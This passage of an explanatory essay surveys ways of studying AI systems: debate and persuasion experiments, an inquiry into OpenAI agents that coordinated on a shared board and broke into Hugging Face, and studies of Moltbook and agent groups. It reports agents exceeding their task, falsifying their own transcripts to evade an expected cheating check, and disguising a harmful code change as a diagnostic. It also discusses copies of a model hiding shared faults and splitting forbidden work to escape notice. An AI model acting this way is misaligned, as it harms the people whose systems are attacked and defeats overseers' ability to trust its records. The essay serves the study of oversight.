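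*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also used debaters with no private source of information. Two copies of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners, and the judges were people with no expertise in these topics. The five experiments had 507 participants in total. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

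The gain from debate is smaller than it looks, because more than half of it only brought the judges up to the 50% they would have got by tossing a coin. The two groups also started at different levels and finished only nine points apart. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for the confident ones, raised the result to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

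Carro and colleagues contrast these results with those of AI judges, most of which didn't gain significantly from debate. But the leading companies' models had less room to improve, because they were already right about 85% to 93% of the time without any instructions about what to believe. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 84.9% before reading a debate and 90.4% afterwards. People would have done much better by asking GPT-5.2 than they did by reading the debates. This was possible only because the weaker model had learned the relevant facts, and it wouldn't work for a question that only the strongest system could answer.

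*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests when debate helps AI judges, using programming and logic problems whose answers a program can check. Debate beat a single adviser only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, judges checked much less once a critic joined, and treated its objections as testimony to be summarised. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

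The gap in ability between critic and judge can be too small or too large. A critic no better than the judge has nothing to add, but if the critic is so much better that the judge can't check its objections, the judge can only decide whether to believe it.

### Persuasion with nobody on the other side

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems have become. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

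| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. In the next experiment, 43 of them spent two more sessions practising against the AI system and studying what it would have said in their place. It still beat them by about four points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length.

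In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to canvassers from a fundraising firm gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI system gave 21.3 pence more. The effects faded. When the researchers asked people about the policies again 5 to 10 months later, the AI system's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

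Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI system's lead to the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted. Across the groups they compared, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well. This suggests that the claims mattered, but the restriction also changed the length and timing of the messages, so the comparison can't show that the claims alone were responsible.

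People can be persuaded without being misled. Whether Britain should adopt a policy has no agreed correct answer, and someone who changes their mind after hearing 37 true and relevant facts has learned something. Worryingly, participants could hardly tell when the facts were false. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. The AI system's skill would therefore be just as useful to a speaker who wanted to deceive.

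Each participant heard only one side, so these results don't show that people would be as easy to mislead if an equally fast opponent could answer every claim. In the single-adviser sessions, which were also one-sided, Khan and colleagues found that persuasive skill made AI judges less accurate. The debate experiments also limited length. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words for a whole transcript, while Hackenburg's AI system wrote about 300 in each reply. A social scientist interviewing an AI system could set a similar limit, which would give them time to check each claim but wouldn't make the claims more accurate.

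### Giving the research to an AI system

Observers can also ask an AI system to do the research. OpenAI already has agents do part of its research. A social scientist could have one system design experiments on another, run them and write up the results.

Suppose an AI researcher reports that a purchasing agent prefers suppliers who send long emails. A person can check this by giving copies of the agent 500 new pairs of emails that differ only in length. They don't need to know how the AI researcher got the idea, and the test would expose a fluke found by trying a hundred comparisons and reporting the best one. If the effect appears again, the person can use it to predict the agent's choices.

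But they have only verified the result. To understand it, they would need to know whether the agent prefers length itself or the extra detail that long emails usually contain, so that they could predict how it would treat a long email full of padding. Michie's test would show whether the AI researcher's report had taught them this. Alex could tell that his advisers' moves improved his position, but nobody tested whether he would have found similar moves in his next game.

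An observer might use a third system to review the AI researcher's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests a way to test this in advance, on problems with known answers. The observer would measure whether the reviewer spots errors that the judge misses, and whether the judge checks what the reviewer reports.

### When a stronger party's word is worth having

As Goldman warned, agreement between informants is stronger evidence if they are independent. If seven independent judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them will be right 71% of the time. Seven copies that always make the same mistakes will be right only 60% of the time. If each independent judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 29% of the time.

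Carro and colleagues saw something similar when AI judges discussed a debate in groups of seven. In groups made up of different models, playing people of different backgrounds, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In groups of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Among the copies, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. An observer who wants a second opinion on a model should therefore ask a different model, preferably one from another company, although models trained on much the same text may still share mistakes.

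Informants also need a reason to expose each other. In the debates, researchers assigned the two sides opposite answers and told them to win. Agents at work have no such assignment, and two copies of a model might both prefer that a fault they share stay hidden. Alex could take comfort in his three advisers' agreement only because he knew that one of them was honest.

Even an honest debater can't help a judge who has nothing to check. Irving and Askell describe a coin toss that both debaters saw and the judge didn't. If one says heads and the other says tails, argument can't settle it. They also describe a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is. The judge can't see the photograph, but each player may reveal a single pixel at the end. In informal play, the honest player usually won by narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller areas. If the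 liar says that a floppy ear is pointed, the players must disagree about some particular spot, and one pixel there can settle the dispute.

Some arguments can't be broken down this way. In 2020, Beth Barnes and colleagues described "obfuscated arguments", which have so many steps that even an honest expert who knows the conclusion is wrong can't find the faulty step for the judge to check.

Questions about why an AI system did something often resemble the coin toss, because a rival system may know no more about the subject's reasons than the observer does. With a copy of the subject, however, the observer can test competing explanations. If two debaters disagree about why a purchasing agent chose a supplier, the observer can ask each to predict what the agent would do if conditions changed, such as if the prices were reversed, and then run the copy in a case where their predictions differ.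 Debaters that know more than the observer could suggest motives and tests the observer would never have thought of, and the observer could still see which prediction came true.

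## Field investigations of AI agents at work

Fieldworkers study what subjects do when no researcher has asked them to do it, either by watching or by reading the records afterwards. This differs from a debate or a test, where the researcher chooses the question. In the summer of 2026, three researchers had a rare chance to do fieldwork on AI agents.

That July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to help break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outsiders examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did, how they worked together and what reasons they gave.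 Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Six days on site

The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth, but worked mainly from two sets of records. One held over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared message board in less than a week. The other held about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

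The first transcripts the team received were a poor sample. OpenAI's staff had picked about 285 by searching for signs of the break-in. To check the coverage, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to match them to transcripts. Fifteen concerned the break-in, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, using a simple search for agents that had used the board during the week in question. This time the team traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set.

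The fuller set showed that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages and reasoning, usually meant an agent of that name, which had sent hundreds of assignments to others. The team had mistaken it for a stage of a joint project.

On the last visit, the team also learned that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or over 7%, contained falsified entries. Those the team found were small, obvious trials, but it might have missed subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity.

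The agents wanted to falsify these records because they expected a program to read them and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Unlike the visitors who wore down the Chicago museum's floor tiles, the agents cared what their traces would reveal, although they were thinking of an automatic scorer, not a researcher.

### From messages to motives

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents wanted to find out how the test was scored. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the inquiry, had reported that they wanted to steal solutions to the test. Both the agents' words and their actions support Wijk and colleagues' conclusion. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the answers, so they had little need to steal any. They were worried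 about the imaginary check for cheating. An observer who knew how OpenAI scored the test, but not what the agents believed about it, would have found much of their behaviour pointless.

The evidence on motives is weaker. The team had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive they expressed. It labeled 97 as interested in the scoring, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The average agent received nearly four of the seven possible labels, so it is hard to tell from them why any particular agent joined. When the model had to pick one main motive, it chose the scoring for about 60% of the agents and solutions or past attempts for about 30%. The team had no time to check the labels in detail. Agents that joined in the busiest hour may also have had different reasons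 from those that started the break-in.

The team could be much more confident about when things happened than about why agents acted as they did. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from the occasions when an agent happened to see the time. To test this method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds in about 139,000 trials. Nobody could test claims about motives this way, because there was no record of the true motives, and a model's written reasoning can omit or misstate what drove its choice.

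Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues saw "substantial peer altruism" in their reasoning. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that one popular account went too far in treating the agents as human, with phrases such as "sacrificed themselves". The transcripts also suggest that some agents volunteered because they had little to lose. Several believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another agent, which thought it would probably pass, prepared a risky experiment and then called it off because of the danger to its own task. These are only a few cases, but a researcher with copies of the model could make the same request to agents with good and bad chances of passing and see whether both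 volunteered.

The investigators were more confident that the agents knew they were doing something unintended. Agents often wrote that the break-in was outside their task, and the team found no agent that had concluded it was part of the test. A few agents held back. One wanted to email a stranger to ask for access to some data, but it asked the other agents for consent and dropped the plan when one objected.

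### A model from the incident as research assistant

Three people had six days to study over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. They couldn't read them all, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search the records and write up the findings. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. It ran about 5% of the agents involved, and an internal OpenAI model ran nearly all the rest.

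The assistants made mistakes that the team took some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had passed off a harmful change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic, and the assistant's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second assistant to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

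Wijk and colleagues warn that they "cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied" in some of its analysis. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident that they would have noticed them.

This matters most for claims that something rarely happened. A search of all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten hits. Only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents alerted anyone. Searches for attempts to deceive people also found few. A careless or overly charitable reader would have produced the same results. The results also depend on the search criteria. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches found around 50%.

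Researchers could measure how much an AI reader misses by planting, say, 20 invented transcripts in which an agent considers alerting someone. If the reader found only ten, it would probably be missing about half the real cases too. This test would catch a careless reader, but a deceptive one might recognise the planted transcripts and report them all.

In a post archived by The Code, one of the investigators wrote that they had reached a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics. The investigator saw no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AI systems that helped with the work, but wrote that understanding such incidents "looks like it is going to get harder". The July agents were easy to catch in one respect, because they announced what they were doing. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board. An agent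 that started using the board without comment would leave much less for a reader to find.

### What the terms of access left out

Before the inquiry, METR had described what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder. The team got only part of it.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
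| Complete transcripts | Nearly all the agents that used the board, with small gaps in most transcripts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site, plus time to write |

The team couldn't rerun the main model, so they couldn't test explanations of the agents' behaviour. They couldn't find out whether the agents would have behaved worse under different conditions, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain a good deal, but the terms didn't allow the team to pursue it.

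The transcripts also covered only agents that had used the board, so the investigators couldn't compare them directly with agents that hadn't. The investigators think impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, which allows an indirect comparison. If, for example, 35% of all the agents had impossible tasks but 80% of those on the board did, agents with impossible tasks would have been about seven times as likely as the others to end up there. Since agents didn't choose their tasks, this would be fairly good evidence that impossible tasks led agents to use the board.

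The published report also doesn't show how common the behaviour was, because it puts the number of agents only in the "tens of thousands". The 1,200 on the board would be 6% of 20,000 agents or 2% of 60,000. The rate in ordinary use could differ, because the agents were working without several of the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

Critics argued that the inquiry wasn't independent because OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could remove any non-public information from the text. This mattered especially, they argued, because the investigators needed the company's goodwill to be invited back. Some wanted outsiders to have the powers of air-accident investigators. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting researchers in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say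 that, apart from what the text notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. In OpenAI's favour, it invited the team back twice and supplied more data each time, and Platformer points out that no law required it to publish so much detail.

The inquiry's narrow scope probably did more harm than the redactions. Air-accident investigators often sort causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, supervision, and the organisation as a whole. The inquiry covered the agents' acts and some of the conditions, such as the impossible tasks, but its scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. An air-accident report with the same limits could describe what the pilot did but not whether the airline had trained the pilot properly.

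### A social network for agents

Researchers did not need a company's invitation to study Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents in the site's first eight months. It found many of the statistical regularities seen in human online communities, along with some differences.

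One shared pattern is that a few posts and agents attract most of the attention. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems. Such patterns are weak evidence about the agents' minds. If a post's chance of getting each new vote is proportional to the votes it already has, a few posts will end up far ahead, whoever or whatever is voting. The site's method of ranking posts could have the same effect.

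*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether the agents were interacting. Thousands of agents commenting on the same popular post can look like a lively community even if they never reply to one another. The study concludes that Moltbook was either a thin imitation of human conversation or a form of social life very different from ours. Ting (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, considers comparisons with human networks not very useful because agents have different motives and ways of communicating. But researchers need some comparison to establish how different agents are from humans. Ting collected only 3,050 posts instead of the intended 10,000 because the site limited data collection.

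A more basic problem is that some of the agents may have been people. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that Moltbook reported over 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, about eight times the number of active agents in the eight-month study. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security company's report that calls the site "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control".

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts to try to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour. The software that ran most of the agents woke them at regular intervals, so evenly spaced posts suggest that an agent was acting alone. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours fits this pattern, while one that posts after gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours was more likely prompted by a person, even though the average gap is the same. The test isn't conclusive, since a person can follow a timetable and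 an agent can respond to events.

The investigators at OpenAI knew which models had written the messages and what instructions the agents had started with. Researchers who studied Moltbook had far more agents to observe but often knew neither.

### A week of ordinary conversations

Logs of everyday use can show how common a behaviour is. In 2025 Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic studied 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude from one week. They had Claude models pick out the roughly 308,000 conversations that called for some judgement and list the values that Claude's answers expressed. They found 3,307 values, and the most common were practical ones such as helpfulness and professionalism. Claude strongly resisted the user's own values in about 3% of conversations, typically when someone asked for something unethical.

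In the logs, Claude also expressed a few values that Anthropic had not intended, including "dominance" and "amorality". The researchers thought these appeared mostly when users had tricked Claude into ignoring its training. Someone writing a test of Claude's values might not have thought to include dominance.

However, users chose their own topics, so the researchers couldn't tell how much a value came from Claude and how much from the kind of person who raised the subject. They also relied on Claude to describe Claude, much as METR's team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. And they studied what Claude said in conversation, which may differ from what an agent does when it works with tools for hours without supervision.

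### Understanding a group without understanding its members

Economists can explain why the price of tin rises without knowing why each buyer wants tin. The OpenAI records suggest that agents' collective behavior can sometimes be explained in a similar way. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a separate place on the board for messages addressed to it, and announced it to the others, but none of them used it. About five hours later another agent, which found the main list too long, independently created its own mailbox. This one received a few messages, and other agents copied it. One of the copies eventually held 124 entries.

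Wijk and colleagues could tell imitation from reinvention because agents mentioned in their reasoning that they were adopting a new convention. To explain why mailboxes spread, an observer needs to know that the main list had become unmanageable and that agents could see what others were doing, but not to follow the technical work discussed in the messages.

Individual agents can still matter a great deal. While it was active, the organiser whose name had confused the team sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

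The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much a group's behaviour can depend on one member. In his example, 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once enough others are rioting. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person riots alone, although the two crowds are almost identical.

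Copies of one model may have similar thresholds for joining in, which would make a group of them unusually prone to all-or-nothing behaviour. If 100 copies would each join only once 20 others had, none would join unprompted, but an organiser who persuaded 20 would soon have the other 80. In the July incident, participation climbed rapidly from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. That fits the threshold model, but the climb began when an agent reported a breakthrough, and the others might have joined because of the news alone.

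To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary what agents know about one another. Laura Ferrarotti and colleagues argued in 2026 for an "interactionist" approach to groups of AI agents, which would study how the knowledge and values a model learns in training combine with its social surroundings. An experiment published in 2025 by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli shows why testing agents one at a time isn't enough. They repeatedly paired copies of a language model and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. The groups settled on shared names without central direction, and some names won far more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start.

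The reverse problem is harder for investigators. If agents split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts and each did one, an investigator could read every transcript and understand every agent without noticing what the group was doing.
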